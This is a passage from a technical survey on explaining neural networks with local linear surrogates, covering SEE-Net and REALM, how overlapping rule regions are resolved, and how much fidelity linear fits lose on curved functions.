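The merged regions recover most of the network's advantage over a single linear model on the bike and housing data, but almost none of it on the kidney data. An explanation with few regions can also still be long. The one for the Parkinson's disease data has only three regions, but the largest region's linear model uses 700 of the 753 features.

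The housing regions show that predicted values rise with house age near the coast and fall with it inland, a difference that a single coefficient for age would average away. But the regions are hard to describe. Seo and colleagues used a decision tree to look for short rules, and the rule they quote for the largest region has seven conditions, some of which exclude narrow bands of values. Three features (income, house age and longitude) were enough to identify that region fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

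Seo and colleagues state that the result is a prediction model in its own right, not an explanation of a network in use. They plot its agreement with the network only for the bike data, measured as the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of predictions. This difference falls as the number of cells grows.

### SEE-Net

In the mixture of linear models, clustering, merging and fitting are separate steps. Seo and Li (2024), in *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net*, train most of them together. A "guidance" network assigns each input to soft clusters at every layer, and trainable switches merge the combinations into a few regions. Once these regions are in place, a second stage trains a simpler model, which is the only part that Seo and Li keep:

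$$\hat y = \sum_{j} v_j(x)\,(b_j \cdot x + a_j), \qquad v(x) = \text{softmax}(Vx + c)$$

The weights v come from a logistic regression, so both the choice of region and the prediction inside it have readable coefficients. The second stage minimises the prediction error on the true labels plus a penalty for weights that differ from those of the guidance network.

On flower photographs, the final model had an AUC of 0.901, compared with 0.927 when the guidance network chose the regions and 0.822 for an ordinary convolutional network. On the small colour images of CIFAR-10, replacing the guidance network with the logistic regression lowered the AUC from 0.859 to 0.775.

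The evidence is weaker for tabular data, where the coefficients are easiest to understand. SEE-Net scored 0.761 on melanoma and 0.778 on Parkinson's disease, compared with 0.739 and 0.765 for a single logistic regression, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 and 0.43). For melanoma, a reader also has to interpret four regions, the largest of which uses 42 features to choose the region and 38 to make the prediction. Seo and Li call this nearly as straightforward as explaining one logistic regression, which seems optimistic.

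### How REALM builds its regions

Cheng and colleagues object that clustering hidden values can separate inputs that share an activation pattern, even though the network applies the same linear model to them. REALM clusters the patterns instead. The patterns come from a second network, the "student", which has one wide hidden layer and is trained to imitate the original network, the "teacher". For the tabular data, the teacher has hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and the student has a single hidden layer of 256 units.

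The student is trained to match the correct answers as well as the teacher's outputs. For numerical outputs, its loss weights the squared distance from the teacher's output by 0.7 and the squared distance from the true value by 0.3. For classification, the loss similarly combines the teacher's probabilities with the true classes.

Cheng and colleagues say that a single layer keeps the number of exact regions manageable, but with eight features and 256 units the classical formula still gives about 4 × 10¹⁴. It is the clustering that makes the number small. Each of the K groups has a centre μₖ with one entry per hidden unit, and the distance from an input's pattern s(x) to that centre is

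$$D_k(x) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j} c_j\,(\mu_{kj} - s_j)^2$$

Here H is the number of hidden units, and cⱼ is ω, a number greater than 1, if the input turns unit j on, and 1 if it doesn't. A mismatch therefore counts ω times as much if the input's unit is on. The distances turn into weights, which Cheng and colleagues call the posterior:

$$\pi_k(x) = \frac{\exp(-\beta D_k(x))}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(-\beta D_i(x))}$$

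Suppose that a student has four units, an input has the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0), and ω is 2. Centres at (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) each differ from the pattern in one place. Their distances are 1/4 and 2/4, because the second centre misses a unit that is on, and ω doubles that difference. The nearer centre gets a weight of 0.56 with β = 1 and 0.92 with β = 10. REALM starts at β = 1 and raises β during training, so the groups begin soft and become sharper. In the experiments on tabular data, most inputs ended up with nearly all their weight on one group.

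Training moves the centres to reduce the weighted average distance. After that, the posterior stays fixed and REALM fits one linear model eₖ per group. The prediction is

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, e_k(x)$$

For classification, each eₖ first converts its linear scores to probabilities. A penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients is supposed to set some of them to zero. (Where several weights are far from zero, the slope of the whole mixture also depends on how the weights change.)

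REALM fits the local linear models to the true labels, except for artificial inputs, which the teacher labels. It adds these artificial inputs to groups with fewer than 50 or 100 training inputs and places them around the group's average, with 5% of the group's standard deviation in each numerical feature. In a least-squares fit, the information an input provides about a slope grows with the square of its distance from the average, so an artificial input provides about 1/400 as much as a typical real one. The teacher therefore has little influence on the coefficients of numerical features, even in small groups.

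Finally, a logistic regression learns to predict an input's group from its features. Cheng and colleagues call it the explanatory gate, although in the main experiments it only explains the assignment of inputs to groups and doesn't make it. Its coefficients have to be compared between groups. On the forest data, for example, higher elevation favours one group over another.

### REALM's results

The tests on tables used hourly bike rentals, California house values, and forest cover types (Covertype). The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets where they are at least 0.01:

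| Model | Bike Sharing (error) | California Housing (error) | Covertype (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 89.5 (3.8) | 0.515 | 0.995 |
| Student | 90.4 (5.5) | 0.525 | 0.991 |
| REALM | 142.3 (4.2) | 0.608 (0.02) | 0.963 |
| One linear model | 203.5 | 0.830 | 0.937 |
| Mixture of linear models, unmerged | 875.5 (379.2) | 0.651 (0.02) | 0.816 (0.01) |
| SEE-Net | 263.0 (2.4) | 3.893 (3.93) | 0.924 |

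REALM closed 54% of the gap between one linear model and the teacher on the bike data with 50 regions, 70% on the house data with 150, and 45% on the forest data with 30. The student predicts nearly as well as the teacher, so almost all of the remaining loss arises after distillation.

The comparison with the two earlier methods is less convincing than it looks. Seo and colleagues reported an error of 60.9 for their unmerged cells on the bike data. Cheng and colleagues got 875.5 for the same method and attribute the higher error to instability in their setup. The newer test seems harder, since random forests had an error of 94.5 in it and 52.2 in the older one. The single linear model's error also didn't vary between runs, which suggests that every run used the same split of the data. But a harder test can't explain a fourteenfold difference.

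On the housing data, the two papers' networks had almost the same error, 0.515 and 0.517. The mixture of linear models had an error of 0.584 with 30 regions in its own paper, while REALM had an error of 0.608 with 150. The features and splits weren't identical, so these results don't prove the older method is better, but they make REALM's lead over it doubtful.

REALM found readable groups of images. For example, it grouped handwritten 1s into those with formal, slanted and thin upright strokes. The local linear models for images use features the student learned, so their coefficients don't apply to single pixels.

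Cheng and colleagues also tested whether each method could recover known regions. They generated 2,000 noisy points from a surface with five linear pieces and set each method to find five regions. In the published plots, REALM's regions follow the true boundaries most closely, while the mixture of linear models misses most of two regions. The paper gives no numerical score for the match.

### Do the activation regions matter?

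To test whether the regions alone make the predictions, Cheng and colleagues replaced each local linear model with a constant, either the region's average outcome or its class frequencies. Predictions got worse on all six data sets, three tabular and three image. They conclude that the predictions depend mostly on the linear models. The test shows that the linear models improve the predictions, but it doesn't show whether activation patterns are a good way to choose regions. One could test that by comparing them with the same number of regions drawn by k-means on the inputs or by a tree with linear leaves, but the experiments include neither comparison.

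More direct evidence comes from a variant called REALM-EG, in which the explanatory gate assigns the inputs and new local linear models are fitted to match. Performance barely changed. The largest loss was 1.6%, on flower photographs, and the errors on the bike and housing data fell slightly.

The housing result is surprising because the gate was bad at predicting REALM's groups there. Its AUC was 0.738, compared with 0.988 for the bikes and 1.000 for the forests. An AUC of 0.738 means that 26% of the time, an input from outside a group scores higher for that group than a member does. If all 150 groups were the same size, an average member would rank below about 39 outsiders for every member of its group. The gate's coefficients therefore explain very little about why a house belongs to its group.

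REALM-EG still predicted house values slightly better, so the exact groups from the activation patterns don't seem to matter much for accuracy on this data. Its simpler regions worked just as well once the local linear models had adapted to them. REALM-EG is also easier to interpret, because its gate coefficients determine the assignment to regions.

When there are many groups, the AUC can be high even if many assignments are wrong. With 50 equal groups and an AUC of 0.988, an average member would rank behind 1.2% of outsiders, which is more than half the group's size. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the gate's first choice is the right group.

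### The number of regions and the stability bound

More regions allow a closer fit but leave fewer examples for each local linear model. Cheng and colleagues tried between 5 and 200 regions. On the housing and forest data, predictions kept improving up to 200. On the bike data, the error fell to its lowest value, 134.7, at 10 regions and then rose.

The main bike result used 50 regions to match the earlier methods. Ten regions would have been much easier to read and apparently no less accurate. But the evidence that error is lowest at 10 regions is weak, because the error was only 7.6 lower than with 50 regions, and the standard deviation over the five runs was 14.0.

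Cheng and colleagues support the trade-off with a bound on how easily noise moves an input to another region. They assume that each region k has a vector vₖ of length at most B and that an input x belongs to the region with the largest vₖ · x. The margin m(x) is the winning region's lead over its closest competitor. If independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every feature, then

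$$P(\text{switch}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m(x)}{2\sigma B} - \sqrt{2\log(K-1)}\right)_+^2\right)$$

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. A bigger lead lowers the bound, and more noise or more regions raise it. If m(x)/(2σB) is 4, for example, the bound is 0.16 for 10 regions and 0.70 for 150.

The real risk under these assumptions is far smaller. In the example, any one competitor overtakes the winner with a probability of at most 0.00003, the chance that a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by four standard deviations. Summed over 149 competitors, this is at most 0.005. The guarantee does weaken as regions are added, but by much less than the formula implies.

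REALM also doesn't satisfy the assumptions, because it assigns inputs by their activation patterns rather than by a linear rule, although the gate in REALM-EG comes close to one. The bound also assumes the margin stays fixed as K grows, but adding regions would normally change it.

Another result bounds the probability of finding the wrong set of relevant features for an input. It assumes that the relationship is exactly linear in each region, that only a few features are relevant, and that the training inputs are already sorted into the true regions. The local linear models that REALM fitted were hardly sparse. In the largest region, they kept on average 17.3 of 19 features for the bikes, all 8 for the houses and all 54 for the forests.

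Cheng and colleagues describe REALM's explanations as stable, but the variation they report between runs is mainly in the prediction scores. They don't measure whether two runs produce the same regions or similar coefficients. Herbinger and Dandl partly did this for trees, using the Rand index.

### Does REALM explain the teacher?

Cheng and colleagues present REALM as an interpretable surrogate for a trained network, but they build its regions from the student's activation patterns and fit its local linear models mostly to the true labels. The main tables also compare predictions with the true labels, so they measure accuracy. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how well REALM's predictions agree with the teacher's.

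The two models' errors set lower and upper limits on their disagreement. On the bike data, the root-mean-square gap between REALM and the teacher must be at least 142.3 − 89.5 = 52.8 rentals per hour, which is more than half of the teacher's error, and could be as large as 142.3 + 89.5 = 231.8.

Fitting local models to the true labels can hide the mistakes that an explanation most needs to reveal. Suppose a network has wrongly learned that a garden lowers the price of a house. A local linear model fitted to actual sale prices would give the garden a positive coefficient, and someone checking the network would miss the mistake. Fitting the local models to the teacher's outputs instead would change the procedure only slightly, and the fidelity R² would then measure how much of the teacher's behaviour they capture.

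This objection doesn't apply if REALM replaces the teacher. A bank that used REALM to make decisions could read the coefficients and weights that produced them, but would have to accept the loss of accuracy shown in the table.

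## Which linear model applies where regions overlap?

An input to a ReLU network has exactly one activation pattern, so two of the network's exact regions can meet only at a boundary. Preto and Finger prove this using their algorithm, which constructs each region by adding inequalities unit by unit. At the first unit where two regions differ, one region's inequality requires the unit's weighted sum to be at least zero, and the other's requires it to be at most zero. Only inputs for which the sum is exactly zero can be in both regions, and the two linear models give the same output for those inputs. The leaves of a decision tree don't overlap either, because every split sends an input to only one side.

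Rules often overlap, as REFANN's rules for cars do, because the conditions of one rule need not exclude those of another. Neighbourhoods overlap too. When LIME explains two similar inputs, it produces a linear model for each, and both models may fit reasonably well for an input halfway between the two.

Allowing overlap can make rules shorter. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, note that the paths through a tree have to fit together, so a path can contain conditions needed only to maintain the tree's structure. On one of their data sets, the paths through a tree had 11.9 conditions on average, while the rules in an overlapping set had 3.7. The two models predicted about equally well, with AUCs of 0.869 and 0.875.

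### Two rules, several answers

Suppose that a surrogate has two rules for a single feature x:

- Rule A: if x is above 10, the output is 2x + 1.
- Rule B: if x is below 20, the output is −x + 40.

Both rules apply between 10 and 20. At x = 15, the answer depends on how the surrogate combines them:

| Method | Output at 15 | Slope at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 31 | 2 |
| B first | 25 | −1 |
| Equal average | 28 | 0.5 |
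| Sigmoid gate, centre 15, width 2 | 28 | 1.25 |
| Larger of the two outputs | 31 | 2 |

Raising x a little raises the output under most of these methods but lowers it if B comes first. A list of rules and coefficients is therefore an incomplete explanation unless it includes the method for combining them.

### A fixed order

The simplest priority rule puts the rules in a list and uses the first one whose conditions the input satisfies. Such a list is called a decision list. Its drawback is that a rule's own conditions no longer describe where its linear model applies. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the stated regions in order of priority, the true region of the k-th model is

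$$T_k = R_k \setminus (R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_{k-1})$$

which is the stated region minus every region ranked above it. With A first, the true region of B is x ≤ 10, although its rule still reads "x below 20". If someone changed the threshold in rule A from 10 to 5, B's boundary would move to 5 as well, without any change to rule B.

True regions can also have awkward shapes. If A held only between 10 and 20 and B held everywhere, B's true region would be two separate pieces. With two features, cutting one rectangle out of another can leave an L-shape or a frame.

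Yang and van Leeuwen give an example about flight delays. One rule gives a 72% chance of delay for winter flights in snow, and the next gives 35% for evening flights from a large hub. In a rule list, the second rule applies only to evening flights from a large hub that are not winter flights in snow. Working out where a rule applies becomes impractical when the list is long. On one data set with twelve classes, a list learner called CLASSY produced 224 rules with about 940 conditions in total, and where the last rule applies depends on nearly all of them.

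*Directional Decision Lists* (2015) treats the same dependence as a strength, because a list can then capture interactions between features without writing them out. This helps prediction, but a reader still has to reconstruct the unstated conditions.

The output can also jump where a true region ends. It falls from 30 to 21 as x passes 10 if A comes first, and rises from 20 to 41 as x passes 20 if B comes first. Switching between the rules would avoid a jump only at x = 13, where both formulas give 27, but neither order switches there.

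### Ordered rules for numerical outputs

*Rule-based Machine Learning Methods for Functional Prediction* (Weiss and Indurkhya, 1995) presents a way to learn ordered rules for numerical outputs. Each rule holds a constant instead of a linear model. The method first groups similar training outputs and treats the groups as classes. It then learns rules for one class at a time, removing the cases each new rule covers before learning the next. A rule's constant is the median output of the cases for which it is the first match.

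The same principle would apply to linear models. If A comes first, B's coefficients should be fitted only to inputs with x ≤ 10, because B makes no predictions elsewhere. Fitting B to all inputs below 20 would let inputs that belong to A distort it. However, the fit then depends on the order of the rules. Weiss and Indurkhya note that deleting a rule changes the medians of other rules, because its cases pass to rules further down the list. Deleting a rule would likewise change the coefficients of the linear models below it.

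They compared their rules with regression trees on seven data sets. The table also includes earlier results by Quinlan for trees with linear leaves. The numbers are average absolute errors against the true values, so they measure accuracy and not fidelity:

| Data set | Cases | Tree with constants | Ordered rules | Tree with linear leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 159 | 1,660 | 1,335 | 1,562 |
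| Servo | 167 | 0.195 | 0.235 | 0.45 |
| CPU | 209 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 28.9 |
| MPG | 392 | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Peptide | 431 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Housing | 506 | 2.74 | 2.51 | 2.45 |
| Telecommunications | 15,000 | 4.10 | 3.76 | – |

The ordered rules had lower errors than the trees with constants on six of the seven data sets, and they needed fewer regions. But the overlap may not be the reason, because the rules, unlike the trees, were also optimised by repeatedly replacing single conditions with better ones.

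A newer comparison, in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026), found no such advantage. The paper studies classifiers that predict some inputs and defer the rest, and compares its trees with the decision lists of Frost and colleagues at the same share of inputs explained. On the four data sets large enough to detect a difference, the accuracies of lists and trees differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The lists did better in an earlier comparison, but each method was tested at only one setting.

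Weiss and Indurkhya argued against linear models because the true function may be far from linear even within one region. They preferred to predict the average of the five most similar training cases in the region. This lowered the error significantly on three data sets, but it gives the reader no coefficients.

### Ranking by specificity or fit

One can derive the order from the rules instead of choosing it by hand. Ranking by specificity puts the narrower rule first, so that it acts as an exception to the broader one. When one region lies entirely inside another, the narrower rule must come first, or it would never apply. But specificity doesn't determine the order of A and B, because neither region contains the other and each rule has one condition.

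Ranking by fit selects the model with the smaller error. A model that fits well over its whole region can still be the worse one in the overlap, so it is better to measure the errors there. With a surrogate, one can also query the network at the input itself and pick the model whose output is closest to the network's. But as with ExplainReduce's coverage, a close output doesn't guarantee the right slope. If the network's output at 15 is 26 and its slope is 2, this method selects B because B's output of 25 is closer than A's 31, even though B's slope has the wrong sign.

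Yang and van Leeuwen object that many supposedly unordered rule sets contain a hidden ranking of this kind. They cite one method that ranks overlapping rules by F1 score, two that use accuracy and one that uses a statistical test. Each rule then has an unwritten condition that no higher-ranked rule applies. They consider this even harder to trace than an ordered list, because the printed rules show neither the ranking nor the overlaps.

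### Priorities in a patent application

*Encoding and Transmission of Knowledge, Data and Rules for Explainable AI* (Dalli, 2021; US patent application 2021/0232940) describes a format for rules with local equations and lists several ways to handle overlap. Each rule has a "localization trigger", the conditions that define its region, and returns an answer and an explanation based on the equation's coefficients. Dalli is also an inventor on UMNAI's patented procedure for extracting such rules.

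For overlapping regions, the application defines a priority vector P, which holds a fixed priority for each rule, and a query vector Q, which in its example marks the rules that the input triggers. A function combines the two into an adjusted vector that picks a single rule. In the example, there are four rules, numbered 0 to 3, and the input x = 30, y = 10 triggers two of them:

- Rule 1 requires x > 20.
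- Rule 2 requires x > 10 and y ≤ 20.

The priorities are P = (1, 1, 2, 1), and Q = (0, 1, 1, 0). The function returns the "first hit", (0, 1, 0, 0), which selects rule 1.

The priorities don't affect this choice, since a first-hit function would select rule 1 whatever numbers the priority vector P contained. The example also doesn't show whether a priority of 2 ranks above or below a priority of 1. Anyone given such a set of rules would therefore need the selection function as well as P.

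The application also allows an aggregation function that merges the results of several regions, or a "probabilistic weighted combination". It does not specify a formula, although different formulas can give the same output with different slopes, as the table for A and B shows.

### Averages

An equal average gives every applicable model the same weight. Between 10 and 20, the average of A and B is 0.5x + 20.5, a formula that appears in neither rule. Averaging therefore turns the two overlapping regions into three non-overlapping regions, each with its own linear model. With more rules, every set of rules that can apply together has its own average. K rules can have up to 2^K − 1 such sets, so ten readable rules could in principle produce 1,023 linear models.

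Averaging makes the jumps smaller but doesn't remove them. At x = 10 the output falls from 30 to 25.5, and at x = 20 it rises from 30.5 to 41.

*Directional Decision Lists* calls classifiers that average several rules less intuitive than decision lists. Weiss and Indurkhya warn that a weighted combination of interpretable models may not be interpretable. Averaging linear models sacrifices less interpretability, because the result is still linear if the weights are constant. A reader can compute its coefficients by averaging those of the rules.

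### Gates and their gradient

A gate can remove the jumps by changing the weights gradually. In the example, the gate gives A the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-15)/2}}$$

and gives B the rest. It replaces the conditions "above 10" and "below 20", so both models contribute everywhere, though A's weight is below 1% at x = 5 and B's is below 1% at x = 25.

At x = 15, both weights are 0.5, so the output is the same as for the equal average. But the slope is 1.25 instead of 0.5, because raising x also shifts weight from B to A, which has the higher output.

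To derive the slope in general, write the mixture as

$$f(x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, g_k(x), \qquad g_k(x) = \beta_k \cdot x + c_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k(x) = 1$$

Here βₖ holds the coefficients of model k, and cₖ is its intercept. The product rule gives

$$\nabla f = \sum_k w_k\, \beta_k + \sum_k g_k\, \nabla w_k$$

Because the weights always add up to 1, their gradients add up to zero. We can therefore subtract f from every gₖ in the second sum without changing the result:

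$$\nabla f = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\, \beta_k}_{\text{average coefficients}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (g_k - f)\, \nabla w_k}_{\text{effect of the gate}}$$

In the example, the first sum is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. The gate's slope at its centre is 1/(4 × 2) = 0.125 for A and −0.125 for B. The second sum is (31 − 28) × 0.125 + (25 − 28) × (−0.125) = 0.75, so the total is 1.25.

The second sum is zero when the weights don't change or all the models give the same output. So the average coefficients describe the mixture's behaviour well where the models agree, but poorly where a steep gate switches between models that disagree. With a width of 0.5 instead of 2, the slope at 15 would be 3.5, steeper than either rule's slope. As the width shrinks to zero, the slope at 15 grows without limit and the gate becomes a boundary where the output jumps from 25 to 31.

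A feature can affect the output even when its coefficient is zero in every local model. For example, if one model always gives 10, another always gives 20, and the gate depends on x, then raising x can change the output.

For a softmax gate, like the one SEE-Net uses, the formula becomes simpler. If model k's score in the gate is aₖ · x + dₖ, then

$$\nabla f = \sum_k w_k \left(\beta_k + (g_k - f)\, a_k\right)$$

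so someone who has the coefficients of both the gate and the models can compute the full slope at any input. This correction matters most for inputs with several sizeable weights, which are uncommon in REALM's results on tabular data.

### Letting the outputs select the model

Another option is to drop the conditions and choose between the models by comparing their outputs. For A and B, the formula max(2x + 1, −x + 40) uses B below x = 13 and A above it. It agrees with the rules wherever only one of them holds, and it has no jump.

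This works because the two lines cross inside the overlap. If B's intercept were 20 instead of 40, they would cross at about x = 6.3. At x = 8, the maximum would then be A's output of 17, although only rule B covers that input.

With more pieces, one usually needs minimums as well as maximums. Take the house-price network with two ReLU units, which has three local linear models. With prices in thousands, its output is

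$$\text{price} = \max\big(150,\ \min(50 + 2 \times \text{area},\ 194 + 0.8 \times \text{area})\big)$$

For a house of 100 square metres, the minimum of 250 and 274 is 250, which is above 150, so the price is 250,000. At 150 square metres, the minimum is 314, which comes from the third model. The formula reproduces the network exactly. The thresholds of 50 and 120 square metres don't appear in it because they are the points where the lines cross.

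Preto and Finger describe how to construct this max–min form, also called a lattice representation, from a list of exact regions. Let pₖ be the linear model of region Rₖ, and say that one model lies above another over a region if its output is at least as high at every point there. A linear program can check this by finding the smallest difference between the two models in the region. The max–min form is then

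$$f(x) = \max_j\ \min\{\,p_k(x) : p_k \text{ lies above } p_j \text{ over } R_j\,\}$$

Each minimum includes pⱼ itself, so it gives the right output in its own region. The danger is that it could be too high in some other region Rᵢ, where the maximum would then pick it up. To rule this out, Preto and Finger require the "lattice property". For every two regions Rᵢ and Rⱼ, there must be some model pₖ such that

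- pᵢ lies above pₖ over Rᵢ, and
- pₖ lies above pⱼ over Rⱼ.

The second condition puts pₖ into the minimum for Rⱼ. The first ensures that pₖ doesn't exceed the correct output in Rᵢ, so the minimum can't exceed the correct output there either.

They give a five-region example in which the property fails. Two of the linear models cross along a line that runs through the interiors of both of their regions, and no third model separates them. The max–min form then gives too high an output in part of one region. Splitting the other region along the line corrects the output, and repeating such splits eventually works for any ReLU network of the type they study.

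Failures seem to be rare. Only one of their 1,100 random networks lacked the property. It had 25 hidden units and 91 regions, and 36 pairs of those regions violated the property. But these networks were small and untrained, so the rate for trained networks could differ.

The max–min form is also limited to continuous functions, because maximums and minimums of linear functions never jump. It can't reproduce a decision list like "A first", or a tree whose linear models give different values at the boundaries between leaves. The house-price formula is easy to read, but a reader of a form with hundreds of models would have to compare their outputs to find out which one applies. The max–min form is mainly used in formal verification, where engineers try to prove that a network can never behave in certain ways.

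### Inputs that no region covers

Rules can leave gaps as well as overlap. An ordered list usually ends with a default for all remaining inputs. For numerical outputs, Weiss and Indurkhya consider a single default value a poor fit, so their method keeps dividing the leftover cases until only a few remain. A default linear model would have a similar problem, because the leftover inputs can lie in several separate regions with different slopes. Weiss and Indurkhya also warn that deleting a rule to simplify the list often opens a new gap.

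An equal average also needs a default for inputs where no rule applies. Softmax gates and max–min forms don't, because they return an output for every input, however far it is from the training data. In the example, both the sigmoid gate and the maximum give 2,001 at x = 1,000, even if no training input was above 30. This is convenient for prediction, but users get no warning that no training data supports the explanation there.

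Dalli's application includes no "else" part in the answers and relies on suitable triggers, possibly with a catch-all rule, to cover all inputs. One of its examples leaves a gap. The example presents four regions first as nested conditions, one of which includes y = 15, and then as a flat list of rules that the application describes as equivalent. In the flat list, one rule requires y < 15 and the next requires y > 15, so no rule covers an input with x above 20 and y exactly 15. This is presumably a typing error, but a program that followed the list literally would have no answer for that input.

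A surrogate could also defer, as the decision lists of Frost and colleagues do, by reporting that no linear model applies and leaving the network's prediction unexplained. We would then have to report the share of inputs covered alongside any fidelity figure, because a surrogate can look more faithful if it skips the difficult inputs.

### Are unordered rules easier to use?

Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced "decision sets" in 2016 so that readers would not have to follow rules in order, as they do in a decision list. A decision set consists of independent if-then rules, each of which predicts a class. According to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), they claimed that decision sets are more interpretable than decision lists and tested whether people could tell which decision each rule led to. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*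 (2019) cites their work for the plausible explanation that readers can scan for the rule that applies and ignore the others.

This advantage depends on the rules being independent in practice. Burkart and Huber describe the method as aiming for non-overlapping rules, but it only penalises overlap. Yang and van Leeuwen point out that when two of its rules conflict, the F1 score determines which one applies. In those cases, knowing what one rule predicts isn't enough to know what the model predicts.

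Discouraging overlap may also reduce accuracy. In Yang and van Leeuwen's tests, their method had a higher AUC than decision sets on 29 of the 30 data sets for which both gave results, and tied on the other. But they used another group's implementation of decision sets, and its rules tended to be too broad to capture finer patterns. Discouraging overlap is therefore probably not the only cause of the difference.

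### Learning rules that agree

Yang and van Leeuwen's method, TURS (Truly Unordered Rule Sets), lets rules overlap but encourages overlapping rules to make similar predictions. Each rule predicts class probabilities estimated from all the training examples it covers. For an input that satisfies several rules, TURS uses the class proportions among all training examples that satisfy at least one of them.

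Suppose the snow rule covers 100 flights with a 72% rate of delay, the evening rule covers 300 with a rate of 35%, and no training flight satisfies both. A new flight that satisfies both gets the pooled rate, (72 + 105)/400, or about 44%. This prediction is deliberately vague. If the flights in an overlap behaved like snow flights, 44% would fit them badly and worsen the training score. The algorithm therefore tends to select rules that don't overlap or that give similar predictions where they do.

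Yang and van Leeuwen tested learned rules on 31 data sets. On 8 of them, the rules didn't overlap at all. On most of the other 23, overlapping rules gave nearly the same probabilities, with larger disagreements on a few. Replacing the combined prediction with that of one applicable rule picked at random changed the AUC by less than 0.01 on every data set, while an older method, CN2, was noticeably more sensitive to the same change. For these rule sets, how one resolves an overlap hardly affects overall performance.

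Decision sets and TURS both concern classification rules that predict a constant within each region. Linear models are harder to make agree. If two linear models give the same output throughout an overlap in which all the features can vary freely, they must have identical coefficients, and one model could serve both regions. In practice, the models could only be made to agree approximately, for example by penalizing the squared difference between their outputs in the overlap. A test like random picking would still have to compare coefficients as well as outputs. At x = 13, for example, rules A and B both output 27, but one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of −1.

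## How much fidelity does a local linear fit lose?

A surrogate uses a linear model in each region, but the network's output there may be curved, whatever rule assigns inputs to regions. The loss of fidelity depends on how sharply the output curves and how wide the region is. In simple cases we can calculate the loss exactly.

### A straight line on a curve

Take one feature and a region of width h with its middle at c, and suppose the inputs are spread evenly across it. Suppose also that the second derivative of the output, which measures its curvature, has the same value M throughout the region. Then

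$$f(x) = f(c) + f'(c)\,(x-c) + \frac{M}{2}(x-c)^2$$

A linear model can reproduce the first two terms exactly. The best it can do with the last term is to replace (x − c)² with its average over the region, which is h²/12. This leaves the error

$$e(x) = \frac{M}{2}\left((x-c)^2 - \frac{h^2}{12}\right), \qquad \text{root-mean-square error} = \frac{M h^2}{12\sqrt{5}}$$

So the error is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the width, and halving the width divides the error by four. The error is largest at the two ends of the region, where it reaches Mh²/12.

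For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, M is 2, h is 1, and the best line is x − 1/6. Its mean squared error is 1/180, and the variance of x² is 4/45, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1/180}{4/45} = 1 - \frac{1}{16} = 0.9375$$

With two equal regions, the lines have slopes of 0.5 and 1.5. The mean squared error falls by a factor of 16, and R² rises to 1 − 1/256, or about 0.996.

### Accurate outputs, wrong slopes

The line fits well by R², at 0.94, but its slope of 1 matches the curve's slope only at x = 0.5. The curve's slope is 2x, which rises from 0 to 2. At the left end, the line has a slope of 1 where x has no effect, and at the right end its slope is half the true value.

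More regions improve the slopes too, but more slowly than the outputs:

| Equal regions | Fidelity R² | Largest output error | Largest slope error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9375 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9961 | 0.042 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.999994 | 0.0017 | 0.1 |

Halving the width divides the output error by four but the slope error only by two. The difference looks even bigger in R², which uses squared output errors, so 1 − R² falls by a factor of 16 with each halving.

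High output fidelity doesn't guarantee correct coefficients, although people sometimes assume it does. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, takes a high local R² to mean that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. This is true if the model's slope hardly changes within the neighbourhood, but R² alone can't show whether the slope is that stable.

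In fact, no R² below 1 is high enough. Add a tiny ripple to a straight line:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100\pi x)$$

Between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of about 1 and an R² of 0.9994, but the true slope varies between −2.1 and 4.1. A fitted coefficient is an average of the slopes across its region. The average slope of 1 still predicts the effect of raising x by 0.3 better than the exact slope at one point does. Which slope is more useful depends on the size of the change in x.

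### How many regions are enough?

With d features, K equal box-shaped regions each have a width of about K^(−1/d) of the full range. If the function curves in every direction, the output error then falls as

$$\text{error} \propto K^{-2/d}$$

To divide the error by four, we have to halve each region's width along every feature, which takes 2^d times as many regions for d features. That means twice as many regions with one feature and 1,024 times as many with ten. Halving the widths makes the slopes only twice as accurate.

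Adapting the shapes of the regions to the function lowers the constant in front of this rate but doesn't change the rate itself. *Adaptive and anisotropic piecewise polynomial approximation* (Cohen and Mirebeau, 2011) surveys the theory for regions that are triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. For smooth functions, it gives a lower bound on the error of the same order, K^(−2/d), provided that the regions shrink in diameter at the usual rate as their number grows.

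But that constant can be very small. It depends on the geometric mean of the curvatures in the different directions, so it is zero if the function is linear in even one direction, and the error then falls faster as regions are added. If only two of ten features have curved effects and the rest enter linearly, the regions can stretch across the full range of the other eight, and four times as many regions are enough to divide the error by four. A decision tree can exploit this when the curved directions are individual features. For a function like (x₁ + x₂)², which curves only along the diagonal, the tree has to split on both features.

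Curvature can also be concentrated in one place. Cohen and Mirebeau discuss powers like √x, which is very steep near zero, in the simpler case where each region is fitted with a constant instead of a linear function. With 100 equal intervals between 0 and 1, the largest error is 0.05, in the first interval. If we instead choose the 100 intervals so that √x rises by 0.01 in each, the largest error is 0.005.

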